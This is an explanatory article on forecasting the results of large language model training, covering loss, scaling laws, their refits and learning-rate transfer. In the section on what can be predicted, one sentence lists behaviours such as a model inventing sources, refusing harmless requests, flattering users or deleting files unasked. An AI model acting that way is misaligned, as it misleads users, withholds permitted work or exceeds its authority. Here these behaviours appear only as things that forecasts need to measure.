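# How far the results of training a large language model can be predicted

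## What does it mean to predict a trained model?

A large language model, the kind of model behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers choose the network's design, a body of text and a training procedure, and computers then spend weeks or months adjusting the network's billions of numerical parameters. The largest runs cost too much to repeat with many different settings. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives this as the main reason for the company's work on prediction. Developers therefore train small models, measure them and estimate what a much larger one will do. Some results of the large run are close to the estimate, but people discover others only when they test the finished model. How predictable training seems depends on which result is being predicted and what counts as a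 prediction.

### From raw text to a finished model

Most developers publish little about how they train their models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, and the paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of training. The larger of the two model sizes has 32 billion parameters.

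Developers first decide which sources of text to include, what to filter out, and how much weight to give each source. They count text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The Olmo team drew a 5.9-trillion-token mix of web pages, academic papers, code and other sources from a pool of about 9 trillion tokens. To choose among candidate mixes, the team trained models of at most 1 billion parameters and compared their scores. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, describes picking the mix with the best predicted benchmark scores at full scale, rather than relying on scores measured in small ablations (experiments that change or remove one component to see its effect). This stage produces a fixed supply of training text, some of it written by other models.

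Pre-training, the longest stage, turns that text into a model. The developer chooses the architecture, the number of parameters, the number of tokens and the hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not adjust. One is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. The parameters start at random values. At each position in the text, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training program then shifts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable.

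The error at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. For example, if the text so far reads "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris", the error is calculated from the probability that the model gave to "Paris".

- Probability of "Paris" 0.50: loss = −ln(0.50) ≈ 0.69
- Probability of "Paris" 0.10: loss = −ln(0.10) ≈ 2.30

A model's loss is the average of these values over a large sample of text, and lower is better. It would reach zero only if the model gave every correct token a probability of 1. No model can do that on ordinary text, because the preceding words rarely determine the next one.

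Compute is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. Developers estimate it for pre-training as 6 × parameters × tokens, which *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) writes as c = 6pd. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction and roughly four more when the program works out the correction. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, so its pre-training compute was about 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. The run took about 45 days, most of them on 1,024 processors. Two much shorter continuations followed, one on selected mathematics, code and question-answering text and one on long documents.

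The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta. The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about Florida's governor, an internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute built from that base model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

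The two answers differ only because of post-training, the stages that follow pre-training. Post-training usually starts with fine-tuning on examples. Developers collect prompts with good answers and continue training the model on them with the same next-token loss, so that it learns to answer questions instead of extending them. These collections have grown from about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people, in the early recipe of OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) to about a million, mostly written by other models, in Tülu 3, according to Lambert.

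In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer fits a second network, the reward model, to those choices, then trains the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The developer decides which prompts to use, who compares the answers and how strongly to train the model towards high scores. Anthropic states in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks. According to Lambert, RLHF mainly affects style and preferences that are hard to quantify, with a smaller gain in ability. The Olmo team used direct preference optimisation, a shortcut that trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

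In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program scores the model's attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics exercises or coding tasks with tests. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used in building Olmo 3, describes the work as split between a generator, which writes the attempts, and a trainer, which updates the model according to their scores. This stage produces what developers call reasoning models. OpenAI, in its description of GPT-5.5, likewise credits reinforcement learning for models that write a long chain of thought before they respond. Developers must choose settings for this stage too, and the Olmo team had little guidance. Ettinger and colleagues call the theory for post-training, and for reinforcement learning in particular, "less developed", and report that they had to run each stage several times to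 find good values.

Evaluation is nominally the last stage, but developers test models throughout training. Anthropic, for example, tests several snapshots of a model during training as well as the final one. Developers choose the questions, the wording of the prompts and the scoring method, and the results apply to one version of the model under those conditions. They also use the results to change the training. When the K2 Team evaluated its largest model after reinforcement learning, it found gaps, including trouble with unfamiliar agent software (programs through which a model issues commands), and added a round of fine-tuning to close them. A forecast made at the start of pre-training is therefore about a model whose later training stages the developers have yet to decide.

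### Deriving, extrapolating and explaining

People use the word "understanding" for three different achievements in this field, and a developer can have one of them without the others.

Deriving a result from first principles means calculating it from the architecture, the data, the objective and the update rule, without fitting a curve to the result itself. Researchers can inspect all four. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers can also record every parameter and every update. They attribute the difficulty to the billions of interacting quantities and to data that are hard to describe simply. They argue that a theory of this kind is emerging, but grant that practitioners still use methods "discovered largely through trial and error".

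Extrapolation requires much less. A developer trains a series of small models, plots a result such as loss against compute, fits an equation (a scaling law) and reads off the value for a larger run. The same method works on a spring, without any theory. If one kilogram stretches the spring 2 centimetres and two kilograms stretch it 4, anyone can correctly predict that three will stretch it 6. Engineers relied on this rule, Hooke's law, long before physicists could derive a spring's stiffness from the forces between atoms. Simon and colleagues list scaling laws alongside Hooke's law and Ohm's law as regularities found by measurement. But under enough weight a spring deforms permanently and Hooke's law fails. Measurements with light weights don't show where that will happen, though a derivation could give both the rule and its limit.

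A post-hoc explanation starts from a result that is already known. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an earlier generation of Olmo models, gives a small example. The developers noticed a link between training instructions that mentioned a date cutoff and some unwanted behaviors, such as inventing cutoff dates and opening answers with "As an AI language model...". They removed those instructions from the fine-tuning data of two later models. Nobody had forecast the behaviors, though the explanation was plausible and useful afterward. More than one explanation can usually be found for a known result, and a prediction about the next model would help distinguish between them.

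### Four things to predict

Loss is the easiest target to define. It is one number, averaged over a large amount of text, and it changes smoothly enough to fit with a curve.

Benchmark scores count correct answers on a fixed set of problems, which researchers also call downstream tasks. The loss alone does not determine these scores, because an average over all text can fall while performance on one narrow kind of problem stays the same or gets worse. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) documents a stretch of training in which a small model's loss kept improving while its accuracy on a grammatical task was below chance. Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities if the pre-training data stay the same. But changing the data is one of the main ways in which developers try to improve a model. The largest K2-Horizon model, for example,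 switched to a new mix after about 7 of its 15 trillion tokens. Post-training can also shift scores substantially with no change in pre-training compute, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes, so a forecast based on that compute alone will miss the shift.

Even a correct forecast of a model's score before reinforcement learning is not enough to predict how much that stage will raise it. Two models might each solve 50 per cent of a set of problems, one by always solving the same half and the other by solving every problem on about half of its attempts. Reinforcement learning works by favouring successful attempts over failed ones on the same problem, so it has almost nothing to compare in the first model but can learn from every problem in the second. Developers take this into account when they prepare the data. The Olmo team, for example,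 discarded prompts that its model already answered correctly too often to provide a useful signal.

Behaviour in use covers what the model does when people work with it, such as whether it invents a source, refuses a harmless request, flatters the user, or deletes a file without being asked. A program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem doesn't measure any of this. Users also write prompts that no test set contains, and behaviour has no agreed scale comparable to loss, so a forecaster must first decide what to count. Errors also accumulate. Lourie and colleagues observe that forecasts of downstream tasks inherit the difficulties of forecasting loss and add those of several further training stages and many separate tests.

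### What makes a forecast a fair test

A forecast is a test only if it is specific, could turn out to be wrong, and is made before the result is known. A curve fitted to known results can match them closely and still not predict new ones, because whoever fitted it could keep adjusting it until it matched.

The timing of a forecast matters because it limits what the forecaster could have seen. OpenAI registered its predictions of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, before training finished, using only information available before training began. Researchers call a forecast preregistered when its author has published or time-stamped it in advance. Without such a record, outsiders have to take the developer's word that the forecast came before the result.

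A specific prediction names the model, the test, the scoring method and a number. "This model will solve between 60 and 66 per cent of these problems on the first attempt" is specific, whereas almost any outcome would fit "The next model will be better at coding". *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), which asks language models to forecast the loss curves of training runs, shows one way to score predictions. It measures the average error of each forecast and checks whether the true values fall inside the stated 80 per cent intervals, as they should about four times in five if the forecaster is well calibrated. It also compares the error with that of a baseline that repeats the last observed value. Loss curves flatten, so late in a run this baseline is already a good guess, and a forecast that cannot beat it has demonstrated no skill.

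A forecast cannot fail if its interval is wide enough to contain every plausible result, or if its author quietly drops it after a miss. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) includes a registered prediction about when certain abilities would appear during training, and prints it as registered even though it was wrong. Published successes are hard to interpret without the misses, because a laboratory that makes twenty forecasts and announces only the best three will look well informed whatever it knows.

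Some researchers see training as largely predictable. They cite forecasts that came true, especially OpenAI's estimate of GPT-4's loss from much smaller runs, and tend to attribute failures to poor method. Lourie and colleagues, for instance, blame insufficient hyperparameter tuning for much of the unreliability of scaling laws fitted to small models. Others point to abilities and habits that developers discovered only by testing the finished model, and object that a correct forecast of loss gives users very little information about what the model will do. Both sides can quote the GPT-4 report, which describes successful forecasts but includes the caveat that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict". The disagreement depends largely on whether the right measurements of the smaller runs would have revealed the surprises.

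## Can the loss of a large run be forecast from small ones?

Developers can usually forecast the loss of a large pre-training run from much smaller ones. OpenAI did so for GPT-4, and in 2026 an open project published its forecast before the result was known and came within 0.2 per cent of the actual loss. But researchers have also fitted curves that matched their small runs almost perfectly and were a poor guide to large ones.

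### Fitting a curve to small runs

To make a forecast, a developer first fixes a recipe: an architecture that can be built at many sizes, a mix of text, a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and rules for choosing settings such as the learning rate at each size. The developer then trains from a few to several hundred small models, varying only the number of parameters and tokens, and records each model's final loss. Finally, the developer adjusts the constants of a simple equation to match those losses and uses the equation to forecast the loss of the large run.

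The equation is usually a power law, in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line, which makes it easy to extend. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted power laws to models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When training text was plentiful, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N as

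L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a fitted constant. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Data and compute followed similar laws, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050. The shape of the network mattered much less than its size. One with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers, which helps to explain why a forecast can manage with so few variables. Why the curves are power laws at all is a question for theory, and the method works without an answer.

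Kaplan's equation falls towards zero as the model grows, which no model can achieve on ordinary text. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the curve had to flatten somewhere, but they saw no sign of it in their measurements. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put a floor into the equation:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here D is the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. A/N^α is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. DeepMind trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

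DeepMind already had a model called Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The equation makes it possible to compare Gopher with a model a quarter of its size that uses similar compute (5.9 × 10²³ operations against 5.0 × 10²³) to read far more text:

- 280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens: 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99
- 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

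The smaller model's size raises its predicted loss slightly, but its additional training data lowers it by much more. According to the fitted law, DeepMind had made Gopher too big and trained it on too little text.

### Forecasts tested on large runs

DeepMind then trained the 70-billion-parameter model and named it Chinchilla. It predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a collection that ranges from medical abstracts to film subtitles. Hoffmann and colleagues had also run a smaller comparison at 10²¹ operations. The best model size for that budget was about 4.7 billion parameters according to Kaplan's law and about 2.9 billion according to theirs. They trained a model of roughly each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

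These results support the advice about model size more than the exact loss predictions. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only two comparable runs at large scale and no tests at intermediate scales. They also warn that Chinchilla's training data was more likely to include some of the test passages because it contained four times as much text as Gopher's.

OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 concerned the loss itself. It used compute C as the only variable:

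L(C) = aC^b + c

Because b is negative, the loss falls toward the floor, c, as compute grows. An equation this simple can work if the recipe already determines how to divide compute between parameters and tokens. OpenAI fitted it to models trained by the same method with "at most 10,000x less compute", presumably meaning that none used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The team made the forecast shortly after the run began, without looking at partial results, and measured the loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data.

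OpenAI says its forecast of GPT-4's final loss was highly accurate, and it plots that loss beside the fitted curve. It did not publish the model's size or compute, and the graph's horizontal axis is scaled so that GPT-4's compute equals 1. Outsiders can see that the forecast came close, but they cannot repeat the fit or check whether OpenAI made other forecasts that failed.

Marin, a project that develops language models in public, has provided a test that is easier to check, because anyone can download the models, the code that rebuilds the training data and the numbers behind the graphs. *About Delphi* (2026) describes a recipe that turns a compute budget into a model configuration, a family of models trained with that recipe, and a scaling law that uses the smaller models to predict the larger ones. The largest model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 628 billion tokens, using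 about 10²³ operations. Marin reports that a preregistered forecast came within 0.2 per cent of this model's final loss, using 300 times less compute than the run. The project also trained models at 10²¹ and 10²² operations with several random seeds (different random starting points), and kept them out of the fit. The repeated runs help to separate an error in the forecast from ordinary variation between runs.

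Much of the work went into keeping the recipe consistent across sizes. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, which describes one of the small models, lists nearly the same design as for the largest, with the same tokenizer, the same width for each attention head (a component that relates tokens to one another) and a similar ratio of width to depth. In every run, the learning rate rises over the first tenth and falls over the last fifth. The optimiser, the algorithm that applies the updates, keeps each of the main weight matrices at its initial overall magnitude, so the developers do not need weight decay and have one less setting to choose. Another rule lowers the learning rate for longer runs.

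To find the best model size for a given amount of compute, a developer also needs small runs in which the model is clearly too large for that compute and others in which it is too small. The 6.7-billion-parameter model, for example, was trained on only 7 billion tokens, about one per parameter, while the largest Delphi model was trained on about 25 per parameter.

Marin also trained a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. It had 129 billion parameters, with 16 billion active for any one token, and used about the same compute as the largest Delphi run. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that the team registered a predicted loss of 2.252 before launch and that the actual loss was lower. A lower loss is good for the model's users, but the difference is still a forecasting error, and it counts against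 the curve as much as an equal error in the other direction would.

### Why two good fits disagreed

Kaplan's and Hoffmann's laws imply different ways to divide a tenfold increase in compute between a larger model and more training text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, so with ten times the compute, the model should be about 5.5 times as large and the text only 1.8 times as long. Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.50, so the model and the text should each grow by a factor of about 3.2.

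Developers acted on Kaplan's answer. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Under Hoffmann's law, a model of that size should be trained on at least 3.7 trillion tokens. Companies had therefore spent a lot of compute on models that were bigger than necessary, which also made them more expensive to run.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run, so a model stopped early never reached the final phase in which the learning rate falls and the loss improves. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation and several others. They reproduced Kaplan's procedure on two text collections, then corrected one feature after another and recalculated the exponent each time. The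 study used more than 900 training runs on models with 5 million to 901 million parameters.

| Procedure | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's procedure reproduced | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Final layer included in compute | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Batch size and optimiser settings tuned for each size, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 |

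The starting value is higher than Kaplan's published 0.73 because Kaplan's team adjusted a raw exponent of 0.88 for batch size, the amount of text the model processes between updates.

The largest change came from a counting error. Kaplan's team had left out the compute used by the model's final layer, which calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary. This layer takes up a larger share of the compute in smaller models. Porian and colleagues found that omitting it understated compute by about 10 per cent for their larger models and about 90 per cent for the smallest, which misplaced the points at the small-model end of the graph.

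Warmup, the period at the start of a run when the learning rate rises from near zero, caused the next distortion. Kaplan's team used a warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens for models of every size. Small models with small compute budgets should have finished training before the warmup ended, so they needed extra text to get past it. This inflated the amount of text that small models seemed to need, so the best amount appeared to grow more slowly with compute than it does.

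Batch size mattered for a similar reason. With the same large batch at every scale, the smallest models received only a few hundred updates. Once Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimiser setting for each model size, the exponent came close to 0.50. They did this without learning-rate decay, which Hoffmann's team had suspected was necessary.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a related conclusion mostly by calculation. Kaplan's team had also excluded embedding parameters, which represent each token of the vocabulary as a list of numbers, from its count of a model's size. Pearce and Song assumed a version of Hoffmann's law, generated artificial training curves for models of the sizes that Kaplan's team had used, and counted parameters as that team had. The exponent was between 0.74 and 0.78, depending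 on the constants. They then trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without.

The two studies differ on how much of the gap comes from counting. Porian's sequence of corrections is more informative because it shows the effect of each one on real runs over a wider range of sizes. Both studies explain the gap after the fact, but they agree that the learning-rate schedule was at most a minor cause and that the problem was mainly in the smallest models.

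Neither problem was visible in the quality of the fit. When Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's procedure, the straight line explained 99.8 per cent or more of the variation in the points on both text collections, about as much as the corrected line did. The procedure had shifted the points in a regular way, which can leave them on a straight line with a different slope. With 100 times as much compute, an exponent of 0.864 gives a model more than 50 times as large, whereas 0.50 gives one 10 times as large.

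In Porian's study, better settings also reduced the loss far more for the small models than for the larger ones. Badly tuned small models therefore make the gains from scale look larger than they are. This supports the complaint by Lourie and colleagues that poor tuning makes small models an unreliable basis for scaling laws.

### How much depends on the fitting

Researchers can also reach different answers from the same training runs. Hoffmann's team estimated the best use of compute in three ways. First, it traced the lowest loss that any run had reached at each level of compute. Second, it grouped models trained with equal compute, plotted loss against size, and fitted a parabola to each group to find the size with the lowest loss. Third, it fitted the full equation for L(N, D) to all the final losses.

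For a 400-million-parameter model, well inside the range the team had measured, the three methods recommended training on 8.0, 7.7 and 9.2 billion tokens. For a 175-billion-parameter model, more than ten times larger than any used for the fit, they recommended 3.7, 4.3 and 12.0 trillion. The team noticed that the equation favoured smaller models and attributed this partly to a slight bend in the data.

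Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found a more ordinary cause. Without the original measurements, they reconstructed 240 of the data points from a graph in Hoffmann's paper, reading each loss from the colour of its dot to within about 0.01. The published equation fitted these points badly, partly because the program searching for the best constants had stopped too soon. Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over the runs when it should have added them up, and the result was small enough to end the search. Members of Hoffmann's team confirmed this.

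The other reason was that the paper rounded β to 0.28, when the team's more precise value was 0.2849. The equation raises a number around a hundred billion to this power, so the rounding increases the data penalty by about 13 per cent.

The refit gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. B is five times as large as before, and its standard error is 1,293. The constants are hard to determine separately because a change in one can largely offset a change in another. The table shows the loss each set of constants gives for Chinchilla, for Gopher and for a hypothetical model with about 200 times Chinchilla's compute.

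| Constants | Chinchilla (70B parameters, 1.4T tokens) | Gopher (280B parameters, 300B tokens) | Imaginary model (1T parameters, 20T tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.94 | 1.99 | 1.80 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.92 | 1.97 | 1.79 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.97 | 2.00 | 1.88 |

All three predict a lower loss for Chinchilla than for Gopher, so the practical advice still holds. But the refit halves the predicted advantage, and the gap between its prediction and the printed law's is twice as large for the imaginary model as for Chinchilla. The refit also removes most of the disagreement between the methods. At Chinchilla's scale, it implies a ratio of around 20 tokens per parameter, which is what DeepMind used, while the original equation implied about 70.

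Hoffmann's team also reported far too much certainty, giving an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent on model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would require around 600,000 training runs, and the team probably had fewer than 500. The early stopping also caused this error. When the team refitted the equation to random samples of its data to measure the uncertainty, the constants barely moved from their starting values.

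Standard confidence intervals assume that the fitted equation has the right form, so they can mislead even when calculated correctly. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, show in a simulation that these intervals contain the true loss less often than they should when the forecast goes beyond the compute of the fitted runs. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) traces systematic errors in the parabola method to loss curves that are steeper on one side of the minimum than the other, and to sets of model sizes that are not centred on the minimum.

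The largest of the small runs strongly influence the forecast. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to the lowest, middle and highest thirds of their compute range, and the lines gave different optimal sizes for large models. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a web page about continued training of the Delphi models, lets readers remove the larger runs from a fit and see its predictions for 10²¹ and 10²² operations get worse. A developer can rehearse the forecast by fitting the smallest runs, predicting the medium ones and checking the error. This can reveal a problem before the developer pays for the large run, but success does not guarantee that the final forecast will be accurate.

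### One recipe and one mix of text

A fitted law describes the result of repeating a particular recipe at a larger size, but some of its features carry over to other conditions. Hoffmann's team repeated its analysis on a collection of web pages and on computer code and found exponents for model size of 0.50 and 0.53, so the advice to increase parameters and text together held for both. When Kaplan and colleagues tested models on other kinds of text, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount and fell at about the same rate.

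A loss value from one dataset and tokenizer does not apply to another. Some text is easier to predict than other text. On the Pile, Chinchilla needed 0.34 bits per byte for code from GitHub and 0.83 for proceedings of the European Parliament. The tokenizer matters because a model that predicts longer pieces of text makes fewer but harder predictions. Kaplan and colleagues point out that some of their fitted constants depend on the vocabulary and therefore have no fundamental meaning. Comparing Marin's loss of 2.252 with Chinchilla's predicted 1.94 therefore does not show which model is better.

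Changes to the training method can shift the whole loss curve. In Porian's experiments, matching the learning-rate decay to each run hardly affected the best model size, but it lowered the loss substantially, and the benefit persisted at larger scales. A developer who fitted a law to small runs without decay and then used decay in the large run would forecast too high a loss. Changing the data causes the same problem. The data mix for the largest K2-Horizon model changed partway through pre-training, so a curve fitted to small runs on the first mix alone would not describe the model's final loss.

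Developers also depart from the best division of compute on purpose. A smaller model costs less to use, so a company that expects many users may train one for much longer than the best division implies. The larger Olmo 3 model was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter, against Chinchilla's 20. An equation that predicts loss from compute alone, fitted to models with the best division, does not apply to such a run. Hoffmann's equation can in principle, because it treats parameters and tokens separately, but the forecast is more reliable if some of the small models were trained with a similarly high ratio of tokens to parameters.

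Another limit is that Hoffmann's team fitted its law to runs that made less than one full pass through the training data. The equation has no term for how often the model has read a passage, so it counts a tenth reading the same as the first. It also predicts that adding parameters always lowers the loss, but a large model trained repeatedly on a small dataset can memorise it and get worse on new text.

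### What a small error in loss can hide

An error of 0.2 per cent in loss is small, but it corresponds to a much larger percentage difference in compute. By the refitted law, Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 is only 0.16 above the floor of 1.82, so further scaling can reduce it by at most 0.16. According to Pearce and Song, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks in proportion to C^−0.178 as compute, C, grows. For a model like Chinchilla, reducing the total loss by 1 per cent therefore takes about 2.1 times as much compute, and reducing it by 0.2 per cent takes about 15 per cent more.

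The same law gives a rough guide to how good Marin's forecast was, though the Delphi models use different text and a different tokenizer. Under this law, increasing compute from about 3 × 10²⁰ to 10²³ operations would lower the loss by about 0.38. Marin's error of 0.2 per cent is about 0.004, or roughly a hundredth of that change. The forecast was therefore far better than a guess that the loss would stay the same, though that guess's error of just under 20 per cent would also have looked respectable.

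For a developer choosing between two recipes, however, a forecast error of 0.2 per cent may be too large, because the effect of an improvement worth 10 per cent of the compute budget would be smaller than that. Small differences in loss also matter when judging Kaplan's finding that the shape of a network hardly affects performance. By Kaplan's own law for compute, lowering the loss by 3 per cent takes about 1.8 times as much compute.

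Chinchilla scored on average 7.6 percentage points higher than Gopher on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, but it did worse in four of them, including college mathematics and formal logic.

Some of a model's behaviour has little to do with its loss. Hoffmann and colleagues had Chinchilla and Gopher each write 25,000 passages without a prompt and used an automatic classifier to score their toxicity. The average scores were 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher, a difference the team considered negligible. They concluded that toxicity in unprompted text is largely independent of how well a model predicts language, so even a perfect forecast of Chinchilla's loss would have given DeepMind almost no help in predicting its toxicity.

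## How are the settings of a large run chosen?

A forecast of a model's loss assumes that the large run will use good settings, but developers have to choose those settings without testing them at full size. *K2-Horizon* describes how the K2 Team compared two batch sizes for its 375-billion-parameter model by training small models with nine learning rates at each batch size. The same comparison at full size would have taken 18 runs of about 2 × 10²⁴ operations each, and the team needed only one run of that size to train its model.

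Developers tune the settings on small models, but the best settings for a small model can be wrong for a large one. They can use theory to correct the learning rate for the larger model. For most other settings, they fit a curve to small runs, copy a value from an earlier model or keep the value that did best in a trial.

### A learning rate derived from theory

A learning rate that is too low wastes compute, and one that is too high can make the loss rise. The best value also depends on the network's width, which is the number of values each layer passes to the next. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained small image classifiers and found that the best learning rate changed roughly tenfold between a width of 256 and a width of 8,192, and that the narrowest network's best rate worked very badly in the widest one.

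Maximal update parametrization, or µP, is a set of rules for adjusting the starting weights and learning rates as a network gets wider. The rules are designed so that each update changes every layer's output by about the same amount, whatever the network's width. They came out of earlier mathematical work on infinitely wide networks.

Each unit in a hidden layer (a layer between the first and the last) multiplies the n numbers it receives by n weights and adds up the products. The weights start at random values, so positive and negative products largely cancel, and the sum grows only as √n. Developers therefore give the starting weights a typical size of 1/√n, which keeps the sum near 1. Each training update moves the weights in a direction that changes the output for the examples just seen, so the changes are correlated with the inputs, and their effects add up instead of cancelling. Their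 combined effect therefore grows as n.

Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each weight's correction by a running measure of that weight's recent corrections. As a result, every weight moves by roughly the learning rate, η, at each step, whatever the width. If the inputs have a typical size of 1, a step can change the unit's output by up to about

n × η

To keep this product constant as n grows, a developer has to lower η in proportion to 1/n. The table shows what happens when a network becomes 16 times as wide, with an invented starting learning rate of 0.001.

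| | Width 256 | Width 4,096, same rate | Width 4,096, µP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of hidden layers | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0000625 |
| Typical starting weight | 0.063 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Typical output at the start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest change in output after one step | 0.26 | 4.1 | 0.26 |

With the old rate, a single step could swamp what the wide layer computed before. Dividing the rate by 16 prevents this.

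Lowering one learning rate for the whole network would not work as well, because the layers don't all need the same reduction. µP leaves the embedding layer's rate unchanged as the model gets wider, because each token selects its own list of numbers there and there is no sum over the width. A rate low enough for the hidden layers of a very wide model would leave the embeddings almost untrained. The output layer's rate falls as 1/width, as in the hidden layers, but its starting weights must also be smaller than usual.

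For their largest test, Yang and colleagues tuned a model with about 40 million parameters and a width of 256, then copied the settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. The tuning used 7 per cent as much compute as pre-training the large model. The large model reached a loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for one that the team trained with GPT-3's original settings. The team reports two flaws in the comparison. The model with the original settings used a different form of attention by mistake, and the one with the copied settings kept diverging until the team switched to more precise arithmetic.

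Yang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in a smaller experiment on translation. They either tuned a 40-million-parameter model directly or tuned a model a quarter as wide and transferred its settings, using the same compute for each method. They repeated the whole search 25 times. The median translation scores were close, at 35.00 for direct tuning and 35.33 for transfer, but the lowest quarter of direct searches scored 33.62 or less, compared with 35.27 or less for transfer. When they copied settings without µP, training diverged.

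Theory does not explain all of this success. Transfer is useful only if the best settings stop changing at a width where the loss is still improving, since otherwise nobody would need the larger model. Yang and colleagues call this pattern a theoretical puzzle. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), the first formal proof of transfer across widths appeared only in 2026, and it covers linear networks, which are much simpler than language models. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that µP's assumptions do not hold in practice and that the theory leaves out warmup, which transfer depends on.

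The derivation also covers only width. In experiments, Yang and colleagues found that many settings carried over to deeper networks and longer runs, but the best size for the starting weights changed with depth. Settings that limit overfitting, such as weight decay (shrinking the weights slightly at each step), did not transfer well because they depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. This matters for language models because developers usually train larger models on more data.

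### Learning rates fitted to small runs

Other developers measure the correction. The K2 Team trained small models with a fixed number of tokens per parameter and found that the best learning rate fell roughly as N^−0.5, where N is the number of parameters active for each token. N is about 27 times larger in the team's largest model than in its smallest, so the rule implies a learning rate about 5.2 times lower. The team made it 5.7 times lower, reducing it from 0.0008 to 0.00014.

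Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, fitted a law with a separate term for D, the number of training tokens:

best learning rate ∝ N^−0.22 × D^−0.35

This is roughly consistent with the K2 Team's exponent of 0.5, because that team increased data in proportion to size, and under that condition the exponents in Zhou's law add up to 0.57. The overall trend in these measurements also agrees fairly well with theory. In a network of fixed depth, the number of parameters grows as the square of the width, so the K2 Team's N^−0.5 is proportional to 1/width, which is µP's rule for hidden layers.

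Studies agree less about whether different layers need different learning rates. Zhou and colleagues tuned separate rates for the embeddings, the hidden layers, the output layer and the router, which assigns tokens to different parts of a mixture-of-experts model, but gained almost nothing over a single well-chosen rate. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer* reports that the embedding layer's rate matters throughout training and that setting it too low makes training unstable.

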